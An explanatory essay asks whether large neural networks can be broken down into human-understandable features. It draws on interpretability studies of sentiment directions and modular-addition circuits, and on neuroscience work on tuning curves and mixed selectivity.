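# Can large neural networks be broken down into features people can understand?

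## What would it mean to break a network down into features?

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output, such as a predicted next word or a name. Engineers choose its general form, and an automatic training process sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it does. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how the trained network works. Much of this research follows a strategy that experimental scientists used long before neural networks existed. They find a few meaningful properties that a system responds to, study each one separately, and explain the system's behaviour as their combined effect. In neural networks, these properties are called features. Neuroscientists have applied the same strategy to brains for decades, and researchers disagree about how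 far it can succeed with brains or neural networks.

### What is inside a network

The basic element of a network is the unit, which many papers call a neuron. A unit receives numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. One common function leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer serve as inputs to the next. The weights stay the same after training, but the activations change with the input.

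The activations of a layer form a list of numbers, or vector, which can be treated as a point in space. If the layer has two units, the point lies on a plane, and each unit supplies one coordinate. If it has 4,096 units, the space has 4,096 dimensions, which nobody can picture, but distance and angle are still defined in the usual way. This space is called the layer's activation space, and each unit corresponds to one of its axes. A direction can also be at an angle to many axes, so that moving along it changes many activations at once, in fixed proportions.

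Training starts with arbitrary weights and a measure of error. It runs examples through the network, computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network of 4,096 units this way on 82 million Amazon product reviews. Training updated the weights a million times over about a month. The network's only task was to predict the next byte of text, roughly the next character, and nothing in the procedure referred to grammar, products or opinions.

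Face recognition works the same way. *Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) discusses FaceNet, a network that converts the 145,200 pixel values of a photograph into a point in a space of 128 dimensions. Training rewards the network only for placing pictures of the same person close together and pictures of different people apart. No one programs it to measure particular parts of the face, such as the nose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that people specify how such models learn but not what they learn, so researchers have to discover any features a network has because they do not appear in its design.

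### Three meanings of "feature"

Researchers use the word "feature" for at least three things, and a claim that is true of one can be false of another. An experimenter-chosen feature is a variable a researcher chooses before looking inside the network, such as whether a review is favourable. An activation pattern is something a researcher finds inside the network, such as a unit or direction whose value rises and falls with some property of the input. A feature in the full sense is a property that the network represents and uses, so changing its internal value would change the output.

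Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace part of the confusion to a distinction from philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is the internal item that carries the information, and the content is the outside condition that the information is about. For example, positive sentiment is a content, and a unit that tracks it is a vehicle, provided the unit helps produce the network's behaviour.

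Neuroscience has the same looseness. Experiments typically correlate the activity of recorded neurons with controlled changes in stimuli or behaviour. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021) observe in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* that researchers commonly take such a correlation to reveal a representation. Penn Today's *defining neural representation* uses the term more strictly. In its example, the brain activity that represents a predator to a mouse accompanies the sight of one and may also cause the mouse to hide or run.

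Sentiment, the favourable or unfavourable tone of a text, illustrates these distinctions. When Radford and colleagues ran labelled film reviews through their network, they found one unit whose values fell into two well-separated groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A cut-off on that unit's value classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, while a classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. They inferred from this small difference that the one unit held almost all the information the network retained about sentiment.

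Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested the inference by removing the sentiment unit. They trained a new classifier on the other 4,095 units, and its accuracy on a standard collection of short film reviews was 91.87%, compared with 91.76% when the unit was included. Accuracy fell on three other collections, but by less than 0.7 percentage points. They also trained classifiers on 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and these usually beat the sentiment unit alone. The small difference in the original experiment therefore has another explanation, which is that the network repeats much of the same information across many units, so combining the sentiment unit with the others adds little to what either provides alone.

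Removing the unit from the classifier leaves the experimenter-chosen feature in place, since the reviews still differ in tone. The activation pattern also remains, since the unit inside the language model still follows sentiment as closely as before. But the classifier's output no longer depends on the unit. A researcher who knew only the correlation between the unit and sentiment could not tell this classifier from one that relied heavily on the unit.

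Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the inputs of a retrained classifier and left the network itself intact, so their experiment shows only that classification did not need the unit. The unit clearly does affect the text the network generates. When Radford and colleagues held it at a fixed positive or negative value while the network wrote reviews, the tone of the reviews mostly matched the sign of that value.

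Whether a network uses information therefore seems to depend on the task, and some philosophers build this into their definition of representation. On Harding's account, a system represents a property for a given task only if it performs the task using the information that its activations carry about that property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this definition makes claims about representation much less general, so they explain less. The objection has some force, because a decomposition that had to be redone for every task would hardly count as a decomposition of the network. But the sentiment unit is a good reason to name the task when reporting that a network "uses" something.

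Later work on language models found a sentiment pattern that does matter to classification. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a direction instead of a unit. The simplest of their five methods subtracts the average activation vector for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones. They then performed an ablation, which means removing part of a network or holding it constant to see what changes. When they deleted only the component of the activations along the sentiment direction as the network ran, the network lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy on film reviews. This is much better evidence than a correlation that the network uses the direction. It also doesn't contradict the earlier finding of redundancy, because the network was not retrained and so could not learn to use something else instead.

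### The reductionist programme

Hasson and colleagues give the name "reductionist program" to the tradition of explaining brains through controlled experiments, and they attribute three commitments to it:

1. Researchers can take the computations behind a cognitive function out of their usual context and split them into a handful of hidden features.
2. People can interpret these features, and experimenters can manipulate each of them in isolation.
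3. Putting the features back together, piece by piece, yields a satisfying understanding of brain and behaviour.

For the network that learned from product reviews, the programme would require that a few properties, perhaps tone, topic and length, explain the network's response to a text. A researcher would have to be able to change the tone without changing the topic or length. The combined effects of the separate properties would also have to predict how the network responds to ordinary reviews, in which all the properties vary together.

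Hasson and colleagues doubt all of this because they think brains and artificial networks both fit huge numbers of parameters to dense data without extracting simple rules. They also warn that the factors in a controlled experiment come from the experimenter's own ideas about the mind or the world, so a simple model of the brain often turns out to be a model of the experimental design. An experiment that varies only sentiment, for example, can find traces of sentiment but cannot reveal that the network was tracking something else nobody had thought to test for.

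Research on artificial networks offers a partial way around this. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two approaches. In concept-based interpretability, researchers start with a concept and look for the component that corresponds to it. In reverse engineering, they first divide the network into components and then try to work out what each one does. Reverse engineering still aims to decompose the network, but it doesn't require the features to be few, and some of its methods return millions. Researchers don't pick these features in advance, although a person or another program still has to interpret them.

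### How a network might store features

A network would be easiest to study if each feature had its own unit, but networks mostly don't work this way. Sharkey and colleagues report that single units respond to several unrelated things, in both artificial networks and brains. In a distributed code, each feature involves many units and each unit takes part in many features, so the meaning of one unit's activation depends on the activations of the others.

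The linear representation hypothesis holds that features in such a code correspond to directions in activation space and combine by addition. If h is the activation vector for some input, then h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a fixed direction and each α is the strength of that feature in the input. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which every concept has this form, from a weak version, in which only some do. They find substantial support for the weak version and a growing list of counterexamples to the strong one.

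According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as directions that overlap slightly. This would explain why single units respond to unrelated things, but it is not the only explanation. Such units can also arise in networks that have enough units to give each feature its own.

These hypotheses bear on the reductionist commitments. If features are directions, manipulating one in isolation means moving the activation vector along its direction without changing any other feature. If the directions also overlap, moving along one also moves the vector slightly along its neighbours, so the manipulation is never perfectly isolated. Whether this side effect matters is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between features.

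### Interpretable to whom, and for what?

A network could have real features that nobody can describe. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts, and they treat only some concepts as interpretable by humans. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. It used a method based on the Fourier transform, which breaks signals into waves, and researchers recognised the method only in retrospect. Readers who know the mathematics can follow this explanation, but most other people would find it opaque too.

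Which decomposition is useful depends on the purpose as well as the reader. Someone who wants to control a model's outputs may need a different one from someone who wants to detect deception or understand how the model handles new cases, and Williams and colleagues conclude that no single decomposition is the true one. For Sharkey and colleagues, understanding a network's decisions means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. This standard is demanding but useful, because an explanation can fail it. It also limits how much depends on the reader, since deleting a component has the same effect on the output whoever reads the description.

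### Six separate tests

Asking whether large networks break down into understandable features raises several questions, and their answers can differ. A direction may be useful for controlling a model even if ten others would work equally well, and a real feature may have no practical use.

- Existence: does the network contain internal variables that stand for properties of the input and that it uses? A few examples would establish the weak linear hypothesis. The reductionist programme needs enough of them to cover the behaviour in question.
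- Recovery: can a method find these variables, and can researchers tell a discovery from an artefact of the method?
- Uniqueness: would another method, or a second run, return the same features? The five methods of Tigges and colleagues gave similar but not identical sentiment directions in the first layer of a small model, with cosine similarities from about 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the review network, a sentiment unit appeared again, with its sign reversed.
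- Stability across contexts: does the pattern mean the same thing everywhere? Donnelly and Roegiest added the single word "Wonderful" to the end of each short film review, and the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units dropped from 91.76% to 52.17%.
- Causal use: does changing the internal value change the output in the way that the label implies? *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) reports a test by steering, that is, by adding a direction to a network's activations. In a model with 3 billion parameters, a sentiment direction shifted the margin between positive and negative predictions by 2.326 at the highest strength, against 0.473 for the most effective of 50 random directions. Some directions labelled as emotion also beat the random ones, but they overlap with sentiment, so the effect need not come from anything specifically emotional.
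- Usefulness: does knowledge of the features allow people to predict or control the network better than they could with simpler methods, such as observing its outputs or training it on more examples?

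## Why might a large trained network have no simple features to find?

The reductionist programme can succeed only if a network works through a few properties that people can isolate. Hasson and colleagues argue that training does not push a network to work this way. Training rewards accurate outputs on very many examples, and a network with enough weights can produce them without capturing the rule that generated the examples. They call this direct fit. They believe that brains also learn by direct fit, using what they estimate to be about 300 million adjustable connections in each cubic millimetre of human cortex.

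### Ideal fit and direct fit

The argument starts from a standard lesson in statistics. Suppose some noisy measurements come from a parabola, y = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂x². A straight line has too few parameters to follow the bend. A curve with dozens of parameters can pass through every point, but it also fits the noise and swings wildly between the points. A parabola fits well with only three parameters because it has the same form as the process that produced the data. Hasson and colleagues call this an ideal fit. An ideal-fit model can extrapolate, predicting correctly far outside the range of the measurements, as long as the same rule holds there.

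They think this lesson misleads people when data are plentiful. A model with millions of parameters can follow dense data closely without wild swings if something in its training restrains it. It then predicts each new case by interpolating between similar known cases, which requires no general rule. Statisticians have usually considered interpolation the weaker kind of generalisation because it fails where there are no examples nearby. But this weakness matters less as the examples cover more of the world. The 200 million photographs used to train FaceNet, a face-recognition network, cover far more of it than an experiment that varies two factors.

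A large network does not always generalise, however. Hasson and colleagues describe an experiment in which a network learned almost perfectly to match images to randomly shuffled labels, and then failed on new images. The same network did generalise when the labels were correct. They conclude that success depends heavily on the data, and they list five conditions for direct fit:

1. The world has a stable structure. People keep roughly the same face from one day to the next.
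2. The examples cover that structure densely and widely.
3. The network has a high-dimensional space in which to encode the examples.
4. The objective, which is the quantity that training improves, rewards distinctions that matter for behaviour.
5. Some form of regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, stops the network from fitting noise.

Features are hard to find because networks typically fill their high-dimensional activation space with a distributed code. This code suits interpolation because similar inputs get similar activation vectors.

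### What the curve-fitting demonstrations found

Hasson and colleagues illustrated direct fit with a network that had one input, three hidden layers of 300 units each and one output, about 180,600 weights in all. They trained it to predict the height of a sine wave from the position along it, using 10,000 points between −5 and 5, and tested it on 10,000 new points between −15 and 15. The predictions lay on the curve within the trained range but bore no resemblance to it outside that range. The sine function itself, which has one free parameter, would have been right everywhere.

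They repeated the test on values that change over time, using a recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries information forward. The training waves had frequencies between 2.5 and 4.5 cycles per second, but none at exactly 3 or 4. The network received 100 values covering one second and had to predict the next 100. It succeeded at 3 and 4 cycles per second and failed at 1, 2, 5 and 6.

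Their last demonstration favours direct fit. They kept the sine wave between −5 and 5 but continued it on both sides with a random walk, a jagged path with no compact formula. They retrained the original network on 30,000 points from the whole range, and it accurately predicted 30,000 new ones. The sine function would have been wrong over two-thirds of that range.

Hasson and colleagues accept that someone who looked inside the first network might well find something resembling a sine function. But they consider it a by-product, present only because the training data contained a sine wave, and the same network fits a random walk equally well. In their view, an interpretable rule found in a network is a property of the data, and the network does not "use" the rule to extrapolate. They are just as wary of concluding that a brain represents an experimental variable merely because the variable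 accounts for much of the variation in neurons' responses.

### Faces, natural selection and glass boxes

FaceNet is Hasson and colleagues' main realistic example. One of its best versions has 22 layers and 140 million parameters, and it reaches 95 to 99% accuracy on common benchmarks. It also works on people who were not in its training photographs. The researchers warn against trying to explain the network by interpreting the 128 dimensions in which it places each face. Those dimensions result from the architecture, the objective and the training examples, and their layout mostly reflects how faces vary in the world. Hasson and colleagues expect that the same network would recognise East Asian faces poorly if its training photographs showed only Western faces.

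Hasson and colleagues compare this kind of learning to natural selection. Variation, inheritance and selection produce wings and retinas without any understanding of flight or optics, and the resulting organisms may die outside their niche. Biologists explain these products through the process that made them, and do not consider evolution a mystery just because it yields no short list of design principles. Hasson and colleagues want neuroscientists to accept the same sort of explanation for networks.

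They therefore reject the common description of networks as black boxes and call them "glass boxes". Engineers specify the architecture, the learning rule and the objective, and they can read every weight. On this view, networks seem opaque only to people who insist on finding human-readable rules inside them.

This kind of understanding explains, for example, why a network trained on a narrow set of faces makes the errors it does. But someone can have access to every weight without understanding what the weights do together. An engineer with a printout of all 180,600 weights in the sine network could calculate its output for any input and still have no idea how the layers divide up the computation.

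### Does the argument rule out features?

A network's failure to extrapolate beyond its trained range is weak evidence that it has no simple features, because a system can break down into understandable parts and still extrapolate badly. For example, the polynomial x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 is close to the sine function near zero and very inaccurate farther away, but it is the sum of three simple terms that anyone can study separately.

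The design of a network may also guarantee the failure. If every hidden unit uses the common function that replaces negative sums with zero, the output of a network with a single input is a finite chain of straight segments, and beyond the last joint it continues as a straight line forever. Such a network cannot follow a sine wave indefinitely, whatever features it uses between −5 and 5. The demonstration does prove that accurate predictions within a range are no evidence that a network contains the rule behind the data. But it compares only outputs with a curve, so it cannot establish what computation produced them.

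The claim about by-products has a different problem, which is that a feature can come from the data and still be part of the mechanism. Natural selection had no plan for the lens of the eye, and the lens's shape reflects the physics of light, but the lens still focuses light, and vision is blurry without it. Physiologists explain vision partly by describing what the lens does. The comparison with evolution therefore seems to support the search for parts, since an unplanned process can build organs with distinct functions. Researchers can do the equivalent of removing the lens in a network. When Tigges and colleagues deleted a language model's sentiment direction, the model became less accurate, even though that direction presumably exists because people write emotional text.

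It is unclear how much Hasson and colleagues would dispute here. If they mean only that networks do not use rules to extrapolate, a network could still use rules to interpolate. They also concede that cleverly designed experiments can expose principles of direct fit, but complain that researchers often ignore how poorly results from contrived stimuli may generalise to natural conditions. Their strongest point is that if faces vary in a hundred or more ways that matter, there is no reason to expect a network that recognises them to rely on a handful of features.

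### A network that adds with trigonometry

The best-known counterexample to the stronger reading, that networks use no interpretable rules, is a small network analyzed in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). Its task was addition modulo 113, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. The network was a one-layer transformer, a simple version of the design behind most language models. It had attention heads, which move information between positions in the input, and 512 ordinary units.

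Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got every training pair right but still failed on most of the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this late jump grokking. The network appeared to have memorised the training pairs first and found a general method later.

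The method turned out to be trigonometric. The network converts each number into an angle, adds the angles and reads off the result. Angles suit the task because a full turn returns to the starting point, just as 113 returns to 0. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network then works as follows:

1. It represents the inputs a and b by cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Its attention heads and units combine these values to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
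3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). This has its highest value, 1, when c is the correct answer.
4. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds the five cosines with different weights, and outputs the answer with the highest total.

With only one value of k, the right answer would score barely higher than some wrong ones. With k = 14, for example, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, and the correct answer scores 1. With all five values weighted equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4, and the correct answer scores 5.

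Nanda and colleagues first found signs of this method in the weights and activations. The table that converts input numbers into vectors had significant components at only six frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of them. For 433 of the 512 units, a simple formula involving one frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activation. These are correlations, so they then altered the network and measured its loss, a score where lower is better. Giving every answer equal probability would produce a loss of about 4.73.

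| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 units' activations with the fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions for the cosines and sines of the five frequencies | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

The network performed slightly better when only the predicted directions were kept, and worse than uniform guessing when they were removed. The features are therefore close to sufficient as well as necessary, which is much more than the sentiment experiments showed. They also meet the reductionist commitments fairly well, since there are only ten directions, a person can understand each one, and together they reproduce the behaviour.

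In some ways, this is an ordinary case of what Hasson and colleagues call direct fit. The network has more than 200,000 weights and only about 3,800 training pairs, and it learned by the usual gradual adjustment of weights. It cannot extrapolate, because it has no way to take in a number above 112. The unseen pairs were scattered among the training pairs, so success on them could count as interpolation. The networks also did not make the late jump without regularisation. These similarities make the example more telling, because a procedure that matches the description of direct fit produced an interpretable algorithm, which the network used to interpolate.

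*Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) adds evidence that learned features matter to grokking, the late jump in test accuracy. It reports that models with random, fixed features do not make this jump on modular tasks, while its own simple network does. The network's weights that solve modular addition have an exact trigonometric formula.

A better reply for a defender of direct fit is that the data came from an exact rule. Modular addition is more like the sine wave than the random walk, and the experimenters again built the rule into the data. The example refutes the claim that no trained network contains usable rules, but it doesn't show that a network trained on faces contains any.

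### Same data, different algorithms

The reply also has a weakness, because the training data do not determine which algorithm a network learns. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that small changes in their settings or initial weights could lead to a different method. They call this method the Pizza, and they call the one found by Nanda and colleagues the Clock because it adds angles, as a clock hand does when it moves through the hours.

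A network that uses the Pizza method also places the numbers around a circle, but it takes the midpoint between the points for a and b instead of adding their angles. The midpoint's direction from the centre gives the sum. When a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. The score for a candidate answer therefore includes an extra factor, |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which shrinks for such pairs. Zhong and colleagues checked this in a network with constant attention by reducing its input representation to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its output scores, while the Clock formula accounted for about 75%. Other networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza method in parallel, and some arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

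The data were the same in every case, so the choice between Clock and Pizza was a fact about the network. This counts against the idea that an interpretable rule is merely a property of the data. It also counts against the glass-box view, because someone who knew the objective, the learning rule and every training example might still have to look inside a network to learn which method it used, which matters because the two methods have different weaknesses. But it is also a problem for reductionists, who would like to decompose one network and apply the result to others.

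Researchers disagree about how fundamental the difference is. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) built on the analysis by Nanda and colleagues to study whether networks that learn related mathematical operations arrive at the same solutions. Later results, including the Pizza, made this look doubtful. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one procedure. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 identify any whole number from 0 to 90. They say the units tuned to one frequency narrow the answer to a group of candidates, and a few frequencies together leave only one. They found this pattern in networks with one to four layers, and the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm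 of the modulus. If they are right, the networks share a strategy but carry it out differently, so whether they have "the same" features depends on how much detail the explanation needs.

### From toy networks to language models

More recent work on small networks also finds this kind of structure. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a small model that combines modular addition with assigning values to variables again has units that follow the predicted cosine waves. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports that a few wave components are sufficient and necessary in networks trained on modular arithmetic in several artificial languages. These are still toy tasks. A harder test is whether similar structure appears in language models that learned arithmetic incidentally from ordinary text.

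Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. Each model represents a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, as makes sense for a decimal system. To test whether the models use the helix, they ran one model on a sum with the wrong first number, inserted activations for the right number and measured how much the correct answer's score rose. The model's real activations raised the score by 8.34, and activations calculated from the helix formula raised it by 7.21. A generic compression of the real activations to the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13. On three other tasks, including integer division, the generic compression did better than the helix, so the helix leaves out something that the model uses.

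The account of addition is also incomplete. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed which parts of the model read the helices for a and b and which parts build the helix for a + b, but they could not isolate the calculation that turns the first two into the third. They suggest that the Clock method may be only one of several that a model uses at the same time. They also cite Nikankin and colleagues, who claim that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics carried by specific units rather than with a single definite algorithm. Such a collection would be closer to what Hasson and colleagues expect.

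One of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, represents the months as a circle, but a later study, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), found that it adds months another way. To answer "what month is six months after August?", the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does not move halfway around the circle, as the Clock would suggest. When the researchers copied part of the model's activations from the question about August into its run on an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14 and never named a month. The circle was not detectable at the point where the model does the addition. Inferring the model's method from the circle would therefore be the kind of error that Hasson and colleagues warn about, in which a meaningful pattern is present but is not used in the way its shape suggests.

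Even so, the real mechanism has recognisable parts. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 units, about 0.2% of the units in one layer. These fall into groups that each handle a different period, such as 2, 5 or 10. The model uses the same units for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. Directions found only from plain sums could also steer the model's answers about months, although the researchers had to amplify them tenfold. This suggests that later processing does not depend on these features alone.

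These findings extend the counterexample from networks built for addition to general language models, but only for arithmetic, where researchers know the exact rule before they start looking. They have no such rule for recognising a face or continuing a conversation, and Hasson and colleagues expect the search for a few simple features to fail on tasks like these.

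## How well have controlled experiments explained brains?

Neuroscientists seldom know in advance what rule a brain follows, and since the 1950s they have relied heavily on controlled experiments to learn what neurons respond to. Some of these experiments led to models that still hold up fairly well. Others gave tidy results that depended on what the experimenter had held fixed.

### Tuning curves and the visual cortex

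Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A neuron's firing rate, the number of spikes per second, corresponds roughly to the activation of an artificial unit. To find out how a neuron responds to one property of a stimulus, an experimenter varies that property, holds everything else fixed, and plots the average firing rate at each value. Neuroscientists call the plot a tuning curve.

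The classic tuning curves come from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the primary visual cortex, or V1, where the cortex first processes signals from the eyes. Nastase, Goldstein and Hasson recount in *Keep it real* (2020) that Hubel and Wiesel showed anaesthetised cats edges at different orientations and found that neurons' firing rates varied in an orderly way with the angle. A typical neuron might fire rapidly at a vertical edge, less at a slightly tilted one and hardly at all at a horizontal one.

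Such findings supported a view of vision that has dominated the field for seven decades, according to *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023). In this view, neurons in the early stages detect simple features such as lines, later neurons combine these into more complex shapes, and neurons at the top stand for whole objects, such as a hand or a friend's face. This is the most hopeful picture for reductionists, because in it each neuron has one meaning, which an experimenter can find by testing one property at a time.

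Tuning curves also led to mathematical models. *In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) describes the standard models of V1 as of about 1985. A simple cell responds to an edge only at a particular position. The model of a simple cell works like a common kind of artificial unit whose inputs are the brightness of each point in the image. Its weights form a filter, and its response is high when the image resembles that filter.

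Complex cells respond to a pattern of the right orientation wherever it falls within their part of the visual field. The model of a complex cell uses two filters, one shifted a quarter of a cycle from the other, and adds the squares of their outputs. If the image is a striped pattern at position φ, the outputs are proportional to cos φ and sin φ. Since cos²φ + sin²φ = 1, the total stays the same as the stripes move.

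### Do the models work on natural images?

Rust and Movshon credit these models with predicting responses to bars, edges and stripes, and with credibly explaining responses to checkerboards, random dots and photographs. Olshausen and Field were much less impressed, estimating in 2005 that neuroscientists understood only 10 to 20% of how V1 works under normal conditions. Nastase and colleagues report that Olshausen and Field blamed this partly on a biased choice of stimuli and partly on a preference for models that are easy to interpret. Olshausen says in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?* that admitting how little is known makes room for new theories.

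The percentage is only a rough estimate, but there was more specific evidence of a problem. Nastase and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by David, Vinje and Gallant in which the tuning of V1 neurons differed substantially between natural and artificial stimuli. Rust and Movshon themselves mention an ambitious attempt to fit a version of the old model to responses to natural image sequences, in which the model explained only a small fraction of the variation. In the same month, Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, noted that a growing number of researchers doubted whether simple stimuli alone could explain the visual tasks animals face in real life.

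Rust and Movshon replied that the old model was at fault, not the artificial stimuli. By 2005 researchers knew that modeling many V1 neurons takes more than one or two filters. They also knew that these neurons adjust their sensitivity to brightness and contrast, adapt to what they have recently seen, and respond less when something appears just outside their part of the visual field. Researchers had discovered all of this using only artificial stimuli, such as bars and stripes.

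Rust and Movshon also argue that the properties of natural images are correlated, so a neuron that fires in response to a photograph may be responding to one property or to another that usually accompanies it. Statistical methods can correct for these correlations, but if the system is complicated, they require an assumption about how the neuron computes its response, which is what the experiment was supposed to discover. Rust and Movshon conclude that researchers should build models with artificial stimuli and then test them on natural ones, except in areas beyond V1 whose circuitry is unknown, where natural stimuli may be the only way to begin.

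The point about correlations is sound and applies to any system that learns from natural data. The defence of the standard model is less convincing. Rust and Movshon say no one has shown a V1 response to natural images that the extended model fails to capture, but they also concede that no one can yet fit the whole extended model to a single neuron. Researchers had discovered most of its components separately. It was therefore still an open question whether the components together would predict responses to ordinary scenes, as reductionists promise.

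### When the effect of one property depends on another

Properties are hard to recombine when they interact. For example, a neuron might receive information about a light and a tone, and fire when exactly one is on.

| | Tone off | Tone on |
|---|---|---|
| Light off | 0 | 1 |
| Light on | 1 | 0 |

Turning on the light raises the response by 1 when the tone is off and lowers it by 1 when the tone is on, so its average effect is zero, and so is the tone's. A model that adds the two average effects predicts 0.5 in all four cases and explains none of the variation, even though the light and the tone together determine the response exactly. The response is a + b − 2ab, where a and b are 1 when the light and the tone are on and 0 when they are off. The product term, called an interaction, contains everything that the average effects miss.

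An experimenter who varied the light in a silent room would conclude that light excites this neuron, while one who varied it with the tone on would conclude that light suppresses it. Both experiments are well controlled, but neither result shows that the effect of light depends on the tone. Testing every combination of properties would reveal this, but ten on-off properties have 1,024 combinations and twenty have more than a million.

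Neurons that respond to combinations of variables have mixed selectivity, which is linear if the variables' effects add up and nonlinear if they don't, as in the table. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (2022) credits the term to a study of the prefrontal cortex by Rigotti and colleagues, and adds that neuroscientists have found little of the linear kind in recordings.

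Brains may benefit from nonlinear mixing. Suppose a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. One input signals the light, another signals the tone, and the neuron should fire when exactly one is on. It must stay silent when both are off, so its threshold cannot be negative. Each weight must exceed the threshold so that either input alone can make the neuron fire. But then the two weights together also exceed it, and the neuron wrongly fires when both are on. A third input that is active only when both are on solves the problem, because its weight can be negative enough to cancel the others.

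*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023) describes a navigation task in which animals had to combine something they remembered with something they saw to tell whether the reward was on the left or right. Some neurons in the back of the cortex responded to a single type of trial, and a relatively small number of them accurately represented the direction of the reward.

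### A memory task with 24 conditions

Rigotti and colleagues (2013) studied mixing in a harder task. Two monkeys saw one object from a set of four and then, after a delay, a different one. In some blocks of trials, the monkeys had to recognise whether a later sequence matched the first. In others, they had to recall the sequence by looking at the two objects in the order they had appeared. The four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two versions of the task make 24 conditions. The researchers analysed 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in complex cognition.

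Many of these neurons can't be described with a simple label. One responded to two of the objects when they came second, but only in the recall task and only after a particular first object. A conventional analysis would hide most of this detail because it averages over the other variables.

To find out how much information the averages miss, the researchers added noise to the recorded data. The noise made each neuron's average response the same in the recognition and recall tasks but kept the differences between individual conditions. A linear classifier using the whole population's activity could still tell the tasks apart, and its accuracy improved as the trial went on and the monkeys had more to remember.

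The researchers also estimated the dimensionality of the activity, which is the number of axes needed to locate the responses to all the conditions. If each neuron added up separate effects, eight dimensions would be enough: one for the baseline, three for the first object, three for the second and one for the task. The estimate reached 24, the maximum for 24 conditions. At that level, a linear readout can divide the conditions into two groups in any of 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, ways. The estimate relies partly on artificial neurons, which the researchers made by relabelling the objects in the real recordings and added to the population.

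When the monkeys made errors in the recall task, the dimensionality of the neural responses fell, but a classifier could still identify both objects as accurately as on correct trials. The fall came from the nonlinear part of the responses, since it disappeared when the researchers subtracted that part. This is awkward for the reductionist programme, because the monkeys made errors even though the separate features were intact and readable. But the result is only a correlation, since the researchers did not disrupt the nonlinear mixing themselves. They suggest that influences outside their control may have disrupted it.

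Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, found mixing more often in the prefrontal cortex of macaques than in the parietal cortex, which is farther back. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (2020) argues that mixed codes are also generally more reliable and efficient, and predicts that brains use them widely, even for tasks that don't require them.

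### How a simple task produces simple data

Mixing would be easy to miss in a simpler experiment. With only two conditions, the average activity of a million neurons gives two points, one per condition. Two points always lie on a line, so the data are one-dimensional however the brain works. More conditions allow more dimensions, but if an experiment varies one property gradually and the neurons' responses change smoothly with it, the points trace a smooth curve that a few dimensions can describe well.

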